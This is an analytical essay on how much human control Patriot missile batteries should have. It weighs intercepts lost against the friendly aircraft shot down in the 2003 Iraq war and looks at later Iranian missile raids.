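Captain Kentel, who commanded the battery at Camp Thunder, told the Los Angeles Times that Patriots could save the lives of thousands of allied troops and Kuwaiti civilians. Thousands of people were in the camps, but a missile with a conventional warhead kills only those near where it lands. In a camp of several square kilometres, they are a small fraction of the population.

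A rough calculation gives the scale. The usual measure of a missile's accuracy is its circular error probable, or CEP, the radius of a circle around the aim point in which half the missiles land. If the misses scatter evenly in all directions in the ordinary bell-shaped way, the chance of landing within a distance r of the aim point is 1 − 0.5^((r/CEP)²). The inputs below are assumptions chosen to be reasonable, not measured values:

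- The camp is a circle 1 km in radius with 8,000 people spread evenly over it, or about 2,500 per square kilometre.
- Iraq aims at the middle of the camp.
- The warhead kills or badly wounds people within 50 metres, an area of 0.0079 square kilometres. About 20 people would be standing or sleeping in an area of that size.

| CEP | Chance of landing in the camp | Average number of people within 50 metres |
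|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 94 percent | 19 |
| 1 km | 50 percent | 10 |
| 2 km | 16 percent | 3 |

The averages fall by half for a camp of 4,000 and rise by half for one of 12,000. With a CEP of 1 km, a leaker (a missile that gets through the defence) would have caught roughly 5 to 15 people on average, depending on the size of the camp.

Soldiers gather in parts of a camp, so casualties from missiles that got past Patriot would have varied widely around the average. Many of these missiles would have hit sand, a road or parked trucks and hurt nobody, but a few would have hit a full mess tent. In 1991 a single Scud killed 28 people at Dhahran by landing on one crowded building. Any one missile that got through in 2003 would most likely have caused few casualties or none, with a small chance of dozens.

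The alarm would have lowered these numbers further, whether or not a battery then fired. When Specialist Bunch sounded it on 20 March, thousands of soldiers ran for bunkers and trenches. A trench protects well against fragments, which cause many of the deaths at a distance from the explosion. But somebody asleep at the far end of a tent might not have reached shelter in half a minute.

The two Seersuckers that Samson described provide a modest check on the estimate. Nothing stopped them, and they came down near a military camp and a city, causing minimal damage and two minor injuries in total. That is at the low end of what the calculation would predict, but two missiles are too few to justify revising it, and neither appears to have landed inside a camp. The missile of 7 April illustrates the high end of the range.

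All of this assumes conventional warheads. The crews couldn't know what the missiles carried, and they were trained to treat every one as potentially chemical. A nerve agent could have drifted downwind to people far outside a 50-metre circle, although most of them would have been wearing masks and suits. So commanders had to fear more harm than Patriot actually prevented.

### The missile aimed at Camp Doha

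The attack of 27 March is the best argument that a single conventional missile could still have mattered a great deal. Lieutenant General David McKiernan, who commanded the coalition's ground forces, was holding his morning update with other senior officers in the operations centre at Camp Doha when they were warned of a launch from Iraq. They put on gas masks and continued the meeting, which a film crew recorded for CNN's *Saddam's Revenge* (2003). A battery across the street from the camp fired two interceptors, and one of them hit the Al Samoud. Air defence staff in the next building extended the missile's track to the ground and found that it ended on or very near the headquarters.

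The building was not hardened. Ken Robinson, a CNN analyst who was in its basement at the time, explained that the Americans had laid out the base to defend Kuwait, not to invade Iraq, and that host countries are often reluctant to let foreign forces build permanent concrete fortifications. A warhead landing on the roof would have hit a room full of people important to the campaign, so the average for a camp of 8,000 is not relevant here.

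McKiernan's deputy, Major General William Webster, believed that the Iraqis had used good intelligence to choose both the building and the hour. They could easily have known about the building, since the Americans had used it for ten years and many foreign workers had passed through the base. Hitting it would have been much harder, because a missile with a CEP of 1 km has a 0.7 percent chance of landing within 100 metres of the building it is aimed at. Even if Iraq had aimed all nine of the engaged missiles at particular buildings, the chance that at least one would come that close would have been about 6 percent, or 22 percent with a CEP of 500 metres.

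Either Iraq was lucky, or the Al Samoud was more accurate than these figures assume, or "on or near" covers a wider area than the story suggests. The last possibility deserves some weight, because the command whose batteries had just made the kill extrapolated the impact point from a track that ended when the interceptor struck. If its estimate was off by 200 or 300 metres, the missile would have landed elsewhere on the base instead of hitting the war room.

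Robinson thought a direct hit would have killed "quite a few people" and caused many problems, but would not have stopped the invasion. The US military kept two alternate command posts running, and one would have taken over, possibly with less senior officers in charge.

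## Whether more human control would have cost intercepts

The coalition tightened its rules twice during the war, which allows a rough comparison. Patriot batteries started in automatic mode with their launchers at ready. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the automatic mode but ordered launchers to standby. After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force required batteries to get its permission before firing. If human control reduces intercepts, Patriot should have done worse as the rules got stricter.

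### When each rule took effect

It is fairly well documented that the launchers were not on standby at first. The system launched by itself at Camp Thunder on 20 March, and a battery fired automatically at a false track about 12 hours before the Tornado was lost. Standby would have prevented both launches. Riggs adds that the batteries were on "weapons free", which he says let a battalion launch without higher approval. He saw no change in that rule, even though the radars kept showing false missiles.

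Hawley is the source for both later rules, but he dates neither. The standby order must have come after the Tornado was shot down, at 0248 on 23 March in Kuwait, and before the F/A-18 was. Hawley doesn't say whether the order covered every battery in the theatre.

Sources disagree about when the F/A-18 was lost. Riggs says just after midnight on 2 April. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974, Thursday 3 April 2003*, a user-edited page, gives 00:45 local time on 3 April, which was still 2 April in Greenwich and Washington. The last of the nine intercepts was on 1 April, so the count is the same either way.

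The Air Force's restriction may have taken a day or more to reach the batteries. According to Riggs, Echo Battery still had the authority to shoot on the day after it shot down the F/A-18, when its screen showed fifteen missiles. Either the restriction hadn't been issued yet, or it hadn't reached the battery, which was out of contact with its battalion.

| Rule | In force | Intercepts |
|---|---|---|
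| Automatic mode, launchers at ready | From 20 March until an unknown date after the Tornado's loss | Four or more |
| Automatic mode, launchers on standby | From that date until the F/A-18's loss | Up to about five |
| No shot without Air Force permission | From shortly after the F/A-18's loss | None |

### Intercepts after the Tornado's loss

About five of the nine intercepts came after the loss of the Tornado, according to the times in the 32nd Command's briefing. The running totals that officials gave during the war are consistent with any number from three to six. If commanders issued the standby order within hours of the loss, about five intercepts took place under it. The intercept of 1 April may be the only one that did if they took a week.

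If the order did come at once, the record is five successes in five attempts, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 48 to 100 percent for the underlying success rate. Patriot would still have had a 33 percent chance of succeeding all five times if the extra step had made it miss one missile in five, and a 3 percent chance if it had made it miss half. The record is therefore evidence against a very large loss of intercepts, but a moderate loss could easily have gone unnoticed.

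A count of hits and misses also wouldn't show whether the standby order prevented intercepts. If a launcher came off standby too late to fire, the Army would have recorded the incoming missile as not engaged. Any intercepts lost this way would therefore be among the Iraqi launches that Patriot let go. If the Defense Science Board was right that Patriot engaged every ballistic missile threatening its assigned areas, the order prevented no intercepts, but the 32nd Command never gave a reason for each missile it left alone.

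The best evidence that the standby procedure was fast enough comes from the F/A-18 case. The battalion's command centre heard from two batteries and ordered the launchers to ready, and the interceptors still launched before the supposed missile's predicted impact. The battalion had time to fire at what it believed was a ballistic missile, but not to find out that it was wrong. This is a single case, and a real Ababil-100 might have left less time.

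The standby order may also have reduced the number of mistaken shots. Of the three known mistaken engagements, those of the false track and the Tornado happened in the first three days of the war, and that of the F/A-18 in the next ten days or so. If the risk had been constant throughout, the chance of at least two of the three falling in the first three days would have been about 13 percent. This is only weak evidence that the order helped, because batteries may have fired at other false tracks that don't appear in the official count.

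### Kuwait's batteries

Kuwaiti crews took part in three of the nine engagements and apparently carried out one of them alone. If they approved each shot manually, their record would be the most direct evidence that doing so didn't lead to missed intercepts, but it isn't clear whether they approved shots this way. MIT Technology Review reports that the 40 American batteries were set to a high degree of automation. The coalition's other batteries may have used the same protocol or a more cautious one.

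No non-American coalition battery shot down a friendly aircraft, but that is weak evidence that their protocol was more cautious. If the two accidents had happened at random among the 62 batteries the Defense Science Board counted, both would have involved American batteries about 42 percent of the time. With the Army's total of 54, the figure is 58 percent.

### Who released the missile that hit the Tornado

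According to the British inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide, and then, in the words of the Ministry of Defence, "the Patriot crew launched the missile". American Forces Press Service reported that Central Command also found that the crew itself fired.

None of this specifies the engagement mode. The Ministry lists the battery's "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, but by this it means that the battery was working without its own data and voice links to battalion headquarters. The term does not indicate whether the computer or the crew fired.

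Hawley's account suggests that the system was in automatic mode before the Tornado's loss, since he writes that putting launchers on standby afterwards let it "remain" in that mode. Both accounts could be right if the battery was in automatic mode only for ballistic missiles, as the batteries in the F/A-18 case seem to have been. The crew would then still have decided whether to fire at an anti-radiation missile.

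The crew most likely launched the interceptor themselves. A battery set to fire automatically at anti-radiation missiles would have launched as soon as the track qualified and an interceptor was ready, and the inquiry would have had little reason to discuss what the crew might have done in the minute they had. "Launched" could still be loose wording for a crew that let the system fire.

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who wrote the preface to Hawley's *Patriot Wars*, also writes in his book on autonomous weapons, *Army of None*, that humans were "in the loop" in the Patriot fratricides but didn't question the automation enough. He argues that a person who defers to the machine can't serve as an independent check on it.

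If a person did approve the shot at the Tornado, human approval alone was not enough to protect the aircraft. The crew saw a symbol on its screen and received no IFF reply. A rule allowed it to fire in self-defence, and it had been trained to fire early. The information it had gave it no reason to refuse. A second person with the same screen and training would probably have approved the shot too.

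Delaying the launch would probably have saved the Tornado, even though requiring human approval did not, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. A rule to hold fire on apparent anti-radiation missiles for as long as was safe would therefore have given the aircraft a good chance of surviving, even with the same crew and display.

Patriot would have lost no intercepts in 2003 under such a rule, because the only target it engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. Planners could not have been certain beforehand that Iraq would fire no such missiles, but they could have based the rule on what they knew of Iraq's arsenal. The British inquiry called for the same approach to the classification criteria.

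### Who released the missiles that hit the F/A-18

Accounts of the second shootdown differ on the order that led to it. According to Hawley, the tactical director told the batteries, "Bring your launchers to ready," and meant only that they should prepare. Riggs's sources describe the same order and add that it set off an automated launch of two missiles. In Central Command's summary, as Ricks reported it, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

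The summary may only be describing the order by its effect, since anyone who knew how Echo Battery was set would have understood an order to bring its launchers to ready as an order to fire. But the tactical director's intent matters here, because a rule requiring approval would have changed little if he had already decided to launch, but would have stopped an unintended shot if he was only getting ready.

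Hawley read the inquiry documents and interviewed people at the Army's air defence centre, so his version of the words deserves more weight than a press summary. The officer's intention is harder to establish, since only he knew it and the Army's board wanted him reprimanded, though Ricks reports that Central Command decided no disciplinary action was warranted. According to Riggs, officers at Alpha Battery had orders to launch at the other F/A-18. This fits less comfortably with Hawley's account, since somebody in the chain of command was evidently willing to order shots that night.

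Alpha's decision to hold fire is the only known case in the war of a crew saving a friendly aircraft by not acting on an order to shoot at it. The officers could do this because their battery needed a person to act before it would launch, possibly because its launchers were still on standby or because it was in semi-automatic mode.

Scharre uses the engineering term "tight coupling" for systems in which one event triggers the next so directly that people have no slack in which to step in. Standby had been the last point at which people could step in at Echo, and the order to prepare the launchers removed it. The same control both prepared the launchers and released the shot, so the battalion lost its chance for a second look when it tried to use it.

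If Echo had been in semi-automatic mode, the order would have readied the launchers, but the crew would still have had to approve the shot. With what looked like a confirmed missile heading for its position, the crew would have been unlikely to refuse unless someone used the extra seconds to check the target's speed.

Whether an operator would have caught the error depended on what the radar was tracking. If the system had misclassified the jet itself, the display would have shown an object moving far too slowly for a ballistic missile, but a false track created by interference could have shown a plausible speed. Alpha's officers evidently saw something in their data that made them hesitate, which makes it slightly more likely that an operator would have noticed. Even so, a rule requiring operator approval seems to have had no better than an even chance of saving Lieutenant White.

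### The Air Force restriction and the strike of 7 April

Hawley argues that the Air Force's rule took Patriot out of the fight, and his judgement is sound for a missile that a battery first detects about a minute before impact. He adds that "luckily" there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down.

On 7 April, however, the headquarters of the 2nd Brigade of the 3rd Infantry Division was hit 18 miles south of Baghdad. *TOC back up after Iraqi missile hit*, an Army News Service article (Lowery, 2003), reports a direct hit by an enemy missile that killed two soldiers and two civilian journalists and wounded 17 soldiers. The brigade was attacking Baghdad at the time. Its staff rebuilt the operations centre and resumed work in less than an hour.

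If that weapon was a ballistic missile that a Patriot battery could have stopped, then Hawley is wrong about the luck, and the restriction may have led to four deaths.

On the day of the attack, officers of the division couldn't tell whether a rocket-propelled grenade or an artillery shell had hit the headquarters, and a division spokesman called it "some sort of a rocket", according to PBS's *Rocket Attack Hits Assault HQ, At Least Four Killed* (2003). Lieutenant Colonel Peter Bayer said that it had destroyed a number of vehicles and left a "sizeable crater", which is far too much damage for a grenade. Army Times' *The stars born on Highway 8* (2023) calls it an Iraqi ballistic missile in the caption to an Army captain's photograph of soldiers inspecting the wreckage.

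A ballistic missile or rocket is the best explanation, given the crater, the vehicles and the wreckage, but the type is less certain. It may have been an Ababil-100 or an Al Samoud, the kind of target Patriot had already defeated, or a FROG-7. Patriot engaged none of the four FROG-7s that Iraq fired during the war.

Probably no battery covered the site, though this is also uncertain. Echo Battery's mission was to protect the 101st Airborne's base near Najaf, roughly 80 miles further south. The area one battery could defend had grown since 1991, but not nearly enough to reach the site. Batteries were moving north behind the advance, so one could have been closer by 7 April. But the 32nd Command recorded four missiles as out of range of any battery, and this may have been one of them. The Defense Science Board's statement about Patriot's assigned areas implies that the brigade's headquarters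 lay outside them.

Bayer thought the weapon might have come from the south rather than Baghdad. If so, the Iraqis fired it from ground the American advance had already passed. A Patriot radar covers only one sector of the sky, so even a nearby battery could have been facing the wrong way.

The restriction therefore probably made no difference on 7 April. Hawley's remark is accurate if he meant missiles within Patriot's reach, but misleading as a description of what Iraq could still fire.

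Luck played a part in the absence of missiles between 3 April and the fall of Baghdad on 9 April, but less than the average rate of attack would imply. Patriot engaged nine missiles in thirteen days. At that rate, about five more would have come by 9 April, and the chance of none would have been less than 1 percent. But eight of the nine came in the first eight days and only one in the next five. At the later rate, the chance of a week with none was about 25 percent. Far fewer missiles were coming by early April, when the Air Force was switching off the defence, and an officer looking at those numbers could reasonably have thought the risk acceptable for a few days.

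Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place and that the Air Force kept the authority to approve any Patriot shot. The US military would probably not have accepted a rule that made missile defence impossible for 14 years. Presumably a controller can give permission in advance when an attack looks likely. If so, the rule mainly protects aircraft when no attack is expected, and the risk of missed intercepts depends on how well commanders predict attacks.

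### What each kind of control would have cost

The table estimates how the events of 2003 would have changed if the coalition had used each arrangement on the ladder of control from the first day. The entries are judgements, and all rows except the first assume that the crews' training was unchanged.

| Arrangement | Intercepts lost, out of nine | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by a trained operator | None, unless a crew wrongly stopped a shot | Possibly saved | Possibly saved |
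| Launchers on standby | None or one | Possibly saved | Lost |
| Automatic fire for ballistic missiles only | None | Lost | Lost |
| The same, with fire held on anti-radiation missiles | None | Probably saved | Lost |
| Operator approval of every shot | None to two | Lost | About even |
| Approval by higher command | Most of them | Probably saved | Probably saved |

Giving crews a veto would not have delayed any shots, so it would have lost intercepts only when crews stopped the wrong ones. After weeks of false tracks, a crew taught to doubt them might have vetoed a shot at a real missile, as Echo's officers would have done if one of their fifteen tracks had been real. The benefit of a veto depends entirely on training. A crew that knew the computer could classify a descending jet as a missile might have waited before firing at the Tornado. In the F/A-18 case, an operator would have had to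 abort the interceptors in flight.

The coalition itself chose to keep launchers on standby, and doing so probably lost it few or no intercepts. If they had been on standby on 22 March, the delay in readying them might have saved the Tornado. But that battery could reach its battalion only through a neighbouring unit's radio, so its crew might have been allowed to ready its own launchers in self-defence, which would have kept the delay short.

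**Limiting automatic fire to ballistic missiles** could not have prevented any of the nine intercepts, since all nine targets were ballistic missiles. But if the crew that shot down the Tornado did approve the shot by hand, the coalition already had this arrangement that night, and it did not prevent the shootdown. The version that also holds fire on anti-radiation missiles is the clearest improvement in the table, because it would probably have saved two of the three men without losing any intercepts. It would not have saved Lieutenant White, because the track that led to his death was labelled a ballistic missile.

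It is disputed whether requiring operators to approve every shot would have reduced the number of intercepts. Crews had between a few seconds and about half a minute to decide, depending on how high commanders wanted the intercept. If a crew had a 90 percent chance of approving a shot at a real missile in time, Patriot would on average have lost about one of the nine intercepts, with a 39 percent chance of losing none. At 80 percent, it would have lost nearly two. Nobody has published measurements that would show which figure is closer. The Camp Thunder engagement is mixed evidence, since the crew checked its target quickly but lost time wondering if it was a drill.

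A late approval could also have left too little time to fire a replacement for an interceptor that malfunctioned. At Camp Thunder this wouldn't have mattered, because the replacement missed and another interceptor destroyed the target.

Requiring operator approval in 2003 would probably have lost an intercept or two at most, and would have had a roughly even chance of saving one pilot. That trade-off is less favourable than critics of the automatic mode tend to suggest. It improves a good deal if crews also have better training or data, because an operator asked to approve a shot then has some reason to refuse it.

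Requiring approval from higher command would probably have saved both the Tornado and the F/A-18. An Air Force controller was much more likely than a Patriot crew to know that friendly jets were in the area, and the time taken to ask him would have allowed the Tornado's track to change. The same delay would have prevented most of the intercepts unless he had given permission in advance. But advance permission to engage ballistic missiles would also have covered the track that led a Patriot crew to shoot down the F/A-18.

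These arrangements don't have to apply to every target. Scharre writes that the Navy's Aegis, which entered service in 1983, lets a ship's captain combine settings for different threats. A crew can require a person's approval for aircraft and allow automatic fire at cruise missiles, which may give less warning. One setting, Auto SM, automates more of the preparation but still requires a person to act before anything fires. A similar setting on Patriot would save the seconds lost when a crew must approve a target before the computer readies an interceptor.

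Aegis crews also prepare separate settings for ordinary conditions and for a saturation attack, in which too many missiles arrive for people to judge them one by one. They write and test the settings months before a deployment and can activate them in seconds. Patriot had only a handful of modes in 2003, so the Army could not have copied this approach during the war. The closest equivalent would have been to switch batteries from semi-automatic to automatic mode when a raid began.

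Requiring crews to approve each intercept would have depended on Iraq firing only a few missiles at a time. A crew that needs six seconds per track and has 18 seconds in total can approve three missiles that arrive together. If ten arrive, seven get through unless the crew approves them as a group or someone has already switched the system to automatic mode. The estimate of none to two lost intercepts therefore applies to the war Iraq fought, with nine engagements over thirteen days, and would be far too low for the war the Army had planned for.

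## How to weigh missed missiles against friendly aircraft

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq "a substantial success" and called the shootdowns regrettable. Its public summary discusses the two under separate headings and does not compare them. Commanders have to, because a rule that protects pilots may expose soldiers in a camp to missiles. A crude way to compare them is to estimate how many people would die under each choice.

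### The break-even point

Suppose tighter control would have saved all three aircrew but let each of the nine intercepted missiles through with probability p, and each missile that got through would have killed L people on average. Tighter control would then have led to an average of 9 × p × L deaths from missiles, so counting only lives, it is the better choice when 9 × p × L is below 3. The table shows the highest p at which it breaks even, including the cases in which it would have saved only one of the aircraft.

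| Deaths per leaker (L) | All three aircrew saved | Only the Tornado's crew of two saved | Only the F/A-18's pilot saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 percent | 22 percent | 11 percent |
| 5 | 7 percent | 4 percent | 2 percent |
| 28 (the Dhahran toll) | 1.2 percent | 0.8 percent | 0.4 percent |

Tighter control breaks even in lives when the number of intercepts it loses equals the number of aircrew it saves divided by L, the number of people killed by each missile that gets through. If it saves three aircrew in a war of this size, it breaks even at three lost intercepts when L is 1, and at about one lost intercept in nine such wars when L is 28.

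These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured p, and it would have varied between missiles. The Dhahran figure comes from the worst strike of the 1991 war, so it is far too high for an average. A missile that got through and was accurate to about 1 km would have killed or badly wounded perhaps 5 to 15 people in a typical camp. Just under a quarter of the casualties at Dhahran died. If the same proportion died in a typical camp, L was between about 1 and 3 for conventional warheads.

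With L in that range, a rule that saved all three aircrew could have lost one to three intercepts and still broken even. No realistic rule would have done quite that well. Requiring operators to approve every shot had about an even chance of saving one pilot, which counts as half a life here, and might have lost up to two intercepts. It would therefore have been worthwhile only if it lost almost none. Requiring approval by higher command would have been worse, because it would have saved three people but lost seven intercepts, a net loss of life even if each missile that got through killed only one person. Holding fire on apparent anti-radiation missiles would have lost no intercepts in 2003 and would probably have saved two men, so it would have been worthwhile at any value of L.

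The same arithmetic applies to a single shot. Let q be the chance that a track is a real missile, A the number of people who die if the battery fires on a friendly aircraft, and L the number who die if it holds fire against a real missile. The expected deaths are (1 − q) × A from firing and q × L from holding fire, so the crew should fire when q is above A / (A + L). This assumes that the interceptor always hits and that the track is either a missile or a friendly aircraft.

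If Bertuccelli's rough figures are read as 1,000 deaths for a missed missile and 10 for a wrong shot, the crew should fire at anything with more than a 1 percent chance of being a missile. If a missed missile would instead kill 3 people and a wrong shot would kill both crew members of a two-seat jet, the threshold rises to 40 percent.

Bertuccelli was puzzled that crews kept using automatic mode although they knew about false targets. Signal detection theory, a standard account of how people pick out real signals from noise, predicts that they should have become more reluctant to fire, but they seemingly didn't. He wondered whether crews thought the loss of an aircrew wasn't comparable to the loss of thousands of civilians. That belief would be enough to explain their behaviour. A crew that accepts his figures for the harm of each loss should keep firing until wrong shots outnumber right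 ones by about a hundred to one. If the crews made a mistake, it was in how much harm they expected from one missile.

### What the sum leaves out

Chemical warheads could change the answer more than anything else. Suppose a conventional missile that gets through kills 3 people, a chemical one kills 200, and one missile in twenty is chemical. The average number of deaths per missile that gets through rises from 3 to about 13, and the break-even p falls from 11 percent to under 3 percent. The 200 is a guess, and soldiers in masks and suits might have suffered far less, but even a small chance of a very deadly warhead can account for most of the average.

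A count of deaths also misses some of the harm from losing a headquarters. If the Al Samoud of 27 March had hit the operations centre at Camp Doha, it would have caused confusion, and possibly deaths elsewhere among troops whose orders came late. Since the command had alternate posts ready, this probably justifies raising L only for that missile, not for all nine.

The sum also leaves out the wounded. The Dhahran Scud wounded more than three times as many people as it killed, while the 2003 shootdowns killed everyone aboard. Giving injuries some weight therefore justifies accepting a lower p than the table shows.

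Other omitted effects favour tighter control. Two of the three dead were British, and an American battery killed them. An ally that loses aircraft this way may restrict where its pilots fly or refuse to place them under American air defence, and either choice weakens the coalition. Pilots may also avoid the batteries without being ordered to. Troops near those batteries would get less air support, and nobody would attribute the resulting deaths to Patriot.

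A more direct danger is that pilots who expect Patriot to shoot at them have more reason to fire first, and a battery without its radar can't intercept anything. Bertuccelli dates the F-16's attack on a Patriot battery to 25 March, two days after the loss of the Tornado, and says that the battery's radar had "illuminated" the jet, meaning that its beam was on the aircraft. There is no public evidence that the pilot was thinking of the Tornado.

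Friendly fire can therefore also lead to fewer intercepts. In the clearest case, the Air Force responded to the F/A-18's loss with a restriction that, in Hawley's view, took Patriot out of the fight. If Iraq had kept firing, the reaction to two mistaken shots might have let through more missiles than moderate human control from the start would have. The formula leaves this effect out because it treats the two kinds of loss as separate.

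Some people would also give a death by friendly fire more weight than a death by enemy fire, because the coalition's own forces chose to launch the interceptor and bear a responsibility for that which they don't bear for an Iraqi attack. If such a death counts double, every percentage in the table doubles. But soldiers asleep in a tent relied on Patriot just as much as the pilots did, and it would be hard to explain to their families why their lives counted for half as much. The weight would have to be very large to justify requiring approval by higher command, while holding fire on apparent anti-radiation missiles is justified without any extra weight.

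### What commanders could know beforehand

The figures of nine missiles and three aircrew were known only afterwards. Before the invasion, commanders had an estimate of 1,040 Iraqi missiles and rockets, seriously feared chemical warheads, and remembered Dhahran. They didn't know that Iraq would fire so few, that none of the nine would carry a chemical warhead, or which aircraft Patriot would hit.

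A commander who expected 100 missiles to threaten defended areas would have had to use 100 instead of 9 in the calculation. If L is 13, to allow for chemical warheads, and three aircrew are at stake, the break-even p drops to about 0.25%. No one could have been confident that a rule that slowed every shot would keep p below that. Automatic fire at ballistic missiles was therefore a defensible choice on 19 March 2003, even for someone who took the danger to aircraft seriously.

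The expected missile threat did not justify all of the Army's decisions. The Army already had warnings about misclassified tracks, false tracks and unreliable IFF. Giving every battery its IFF codes, warning pilots and training crews on false tracks would have taken money and effort but would not have delayed any shot at a real missile, so the case for these measures didn't depend on how many missiles Iraq would fire. The forecast of a large missile attack also didn't justify firing quickly at apparent anti-radiation missiles, which the forecast did not list.

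By the start of April, the commanders knew that Patriot had engaged only one missile in five days, that nobody had reported a chemical attack, and that an American battery had killed two British airmen. A commander who expected two more missiles and saw an even chance that the existing rules would kill another pilot would have had a break-even p of 0.5 / (2 × 3), or about 8 percent, with L at 3. If he still feared chemical warheads and kept L at 13, it would have been about 2 percent. Both figures are well above the pre-war one, although the weapon, crews and modes were the same.

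The two accidents should be judged somewhat differently. When Patriot shot down the Tornado, the war was three days old and Iraq might still have been holding back its main attack. Criticism of the Army over that loss mostly concerns anti-radiation missiles and the missing links and codes. By the time the F/A-18 was lost, the Army had also had ten days to ask whether a plan built for a huge Iraqi attack still made sense, and the standby order had left the automatic mode in place.

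Outcomes are a poor guide to whether such a choice was right. Suppose each leaker has a one-in-ten chance of killing 28 people and otherwise kills nobody. The average is 2.8 deaths, and the break-even p is 12 percent. If commanders accepted that p to save three aircrew, about nine wars in ten would end without a death from a leaker, and the tighter rule would look correct. In the remaining war, at least 28 soldiers would die, and an inquiry would probably condemn the same decision. Patriot's supporters should be equally careful with the perfect score of 2003, because it doesn't show how large the risk was.

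### How the size of the attack changes the answer

A slow rule does more harm the more missiles the enemy fires. The danger to friendly aircraft grows mainly with the number of flights and batteries, and doesn't necessarily grow with the number of enemy missiles. If the three aircrew were still the only ones at risk, and L were 3, tighter control could lose up to 11 percent of intercepts in a war of nine missiles before it did more harm than good, but only 1 percent in a war of 100.

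The timing of the missiles matters as well as their total number, because p rises when they arrive faster than a crew can approve engagements. This supports the Defense Science Board's view that defending against heavy attacks requires a largely automatic design.

The compromise of requiring approval to fire on quiet days and firing automatically during raids works best if friendly aircraft are mostly in danger between raids, when a false track is more likely than a real missile. The public accounts of the 2003 shootdowns fit this pattern, since neither mentions a real Iraqi missile in the air near the battery. But in the mixed attacks that the Board expected in future wars, pilots would lose the protection of the approval requirement when the sky was most confusing.

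Iran's attacks of 2025 and 2026 were the first in which American Patriot crews faced anything like the raids the Army had prepared for in 2003. TWZ's *Army Downed More Than 1,400 Iranian Missiles And Drones During Epic Fury* gives the official totals. Lieutenant General John Rafferty, head of the Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, supplied the Army's figures, and Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, gave Congress the combined figures for the United States and its partners.

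| War | Official count | Ballistic missiles per day |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 9 ballistic missiles engaged by Patriot in thirteen days | 0.7 |
| Iran, June 2025 | 125 ballistic missiles engaged by the US Army in twelve days | 10 |
| Iran, 2026 | More than 1,500 ballistic missiles and 6,000 attack drones intercepted by all partners | About 38, if all came before the April ceasefire |

The counts aren't quite comparable because the later ones include other weapons, such as THAAD, an Army system that intercepts ballistic missiles at higher altitudes than Patriot. The Army's own share in 2026 was more than 1,200 missiles and drones of all kinds. The difference in scale from 2003 is too large for these details to matter much.

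Suppose a war involves 1,500 ballistic missiles and each lost intercept leads to three deaths on average (L = 3). A rule that saved six aircrew would break even if it lost two intercepts, or one in 750. Requiring operators to approve every shot is very unlikely to keep the loss rate that low in a crowded raid.

### Al Udeid, June 2025

Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar on 23 June 2025. President Trump said Iran had warned it would fire 14, while the Libertarian Institute's *Symbolic Iran Missile Attack on US Base Required ‘Largest Patriot Missile Engagement’* (2025) puts the number at 19. General Caine believed the defence was the largest single Patriot engagement in American history, but wouldn't say how many interceptors the crews had fired.

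Altman (2025), in *Largest Patriot Missile Salvo In U.S. Military History Launched Defending Al Udeid*, reports Caine's account of the defence. Two American Patriot batteries, with about 44 soldiers, stayed on the base and fought alongside Qatari Patriot crews. The tactical director was a first lieutenant of 25 or 26, who sat beside an operator responsible for warning of an attack. Outside, a sergeant and four soldiers turned a key that gave the lieutenant control of the missiles. In Fox News' *Joint Chiefs chair Dan Caine spotlights 44 heroes who defended US base*, Caine calls the lieutenant "the sole person responsible to defend this base".

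This put authority over the shot very low in the chain of command. If the Air Force still had the right to approve any Patriot shot, as Hawley reported in 2017, a higher headquarters presumably gave permission before the attack. It had time to do so. Caine said that warnings of an attack arrived that morning, and the missiles came at about 7:30 p.m. In between, the crews got orders to point their batteries north.

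Caine didn't say whether the batteries were in automatic or semi-automatic mode. If one person needs six seconds to judge a track, approving 14 in turn takes 84 of the roughly 120 seconds available, which leaves little time for the radar to confirm the tracks or for the interceptors to fly. Two crews sharing the work would need 42 seconds each, which might just fit. The raid was therefore close to the limit of what people could approve shot by shot, and we can't tell from it which mode the crews used or needed.

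Friendly aircraft were also unusually easy to protect at Al Udeid. Satellite images showed that most planes had left the base days earlier. When commanders can clear the airspace, automatic fire puts very few friendly pilots at risk, whatever the size of the raid.

They had also evacuated most of the base, which normally houses about 10,000 people and contains the air operations centre for the whole region. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iranian Ballistic Missile Hit US Air Base in Qatar in June* reports that the Pentagon later admitted one missile struck the base. US officials said the attack caused no casualties. With nobody near the impact, L is zero, so if only lives are counted, the break-even formula sets no limit on how many intercepts a cautious rule may lose.

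Moving people and aircraft reduces the harm from both kinds of error, but it requires hours of warning and the ability to do without the base for a day. In 2003 the coalition could not do this because it was flying more than a thousand sorties a day and had camps full of troops waiting to advance.

### The war of 2026

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, Patriot and other defences faced ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and drones while American and partner aircraft were flying over the same region. The Defense Science Board had predicted this combination.

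Descriptions of engagement authority in this war give little detail. In TWZ's *Retired Patriot Battalion Commander On The Challenges Of Defeating Iran’s Barrages*, David Shank, a retired Army colonel who once ran the Air Defense Artillery School, said that a human decision-maker ultimately directs a lower unit to engage a specific target. He had no command in the war and was listing what investigators would examine after a failed intercept. His account suggests that people still assign targets, but leaves unclear whether the lower unit then fires in automatic mode. Rafferty, who was in command, wanted better data systems to help people "make decisions to engage targets faster", which suggests that decision time was still a problem.

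Shank also said that one Patriot battery's radar can now supply tracks to another battery. A crew with a broken data link in 2003 had no such help. But sharing tracks could also repeat the problem in the F/A-18 case, where two batteries appeared to confirm each other's mistake.

The worst attack on American forces came on the war's second day, when an Iranian drone hit a command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. It killed six soldiers and wounded more than 30, according to Anews' *Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses* (2026). No radar detected the drone, according to the Army's report, as described in The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The soldiers had spent the morning in bunkers, but about 20 minutes before the strike they heard an all-clear and took off their helmets.

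An L of 6 would put the break-even p for 2003 at 5 to 6 percent, but 6 is too high for an average because it comes from the deadliest strike of the war. That strike shows that the alarm, which lowers L when it works, can fail along with the radar. It is not evidence against human control, since a battery in any mode needs a track before it can fire.

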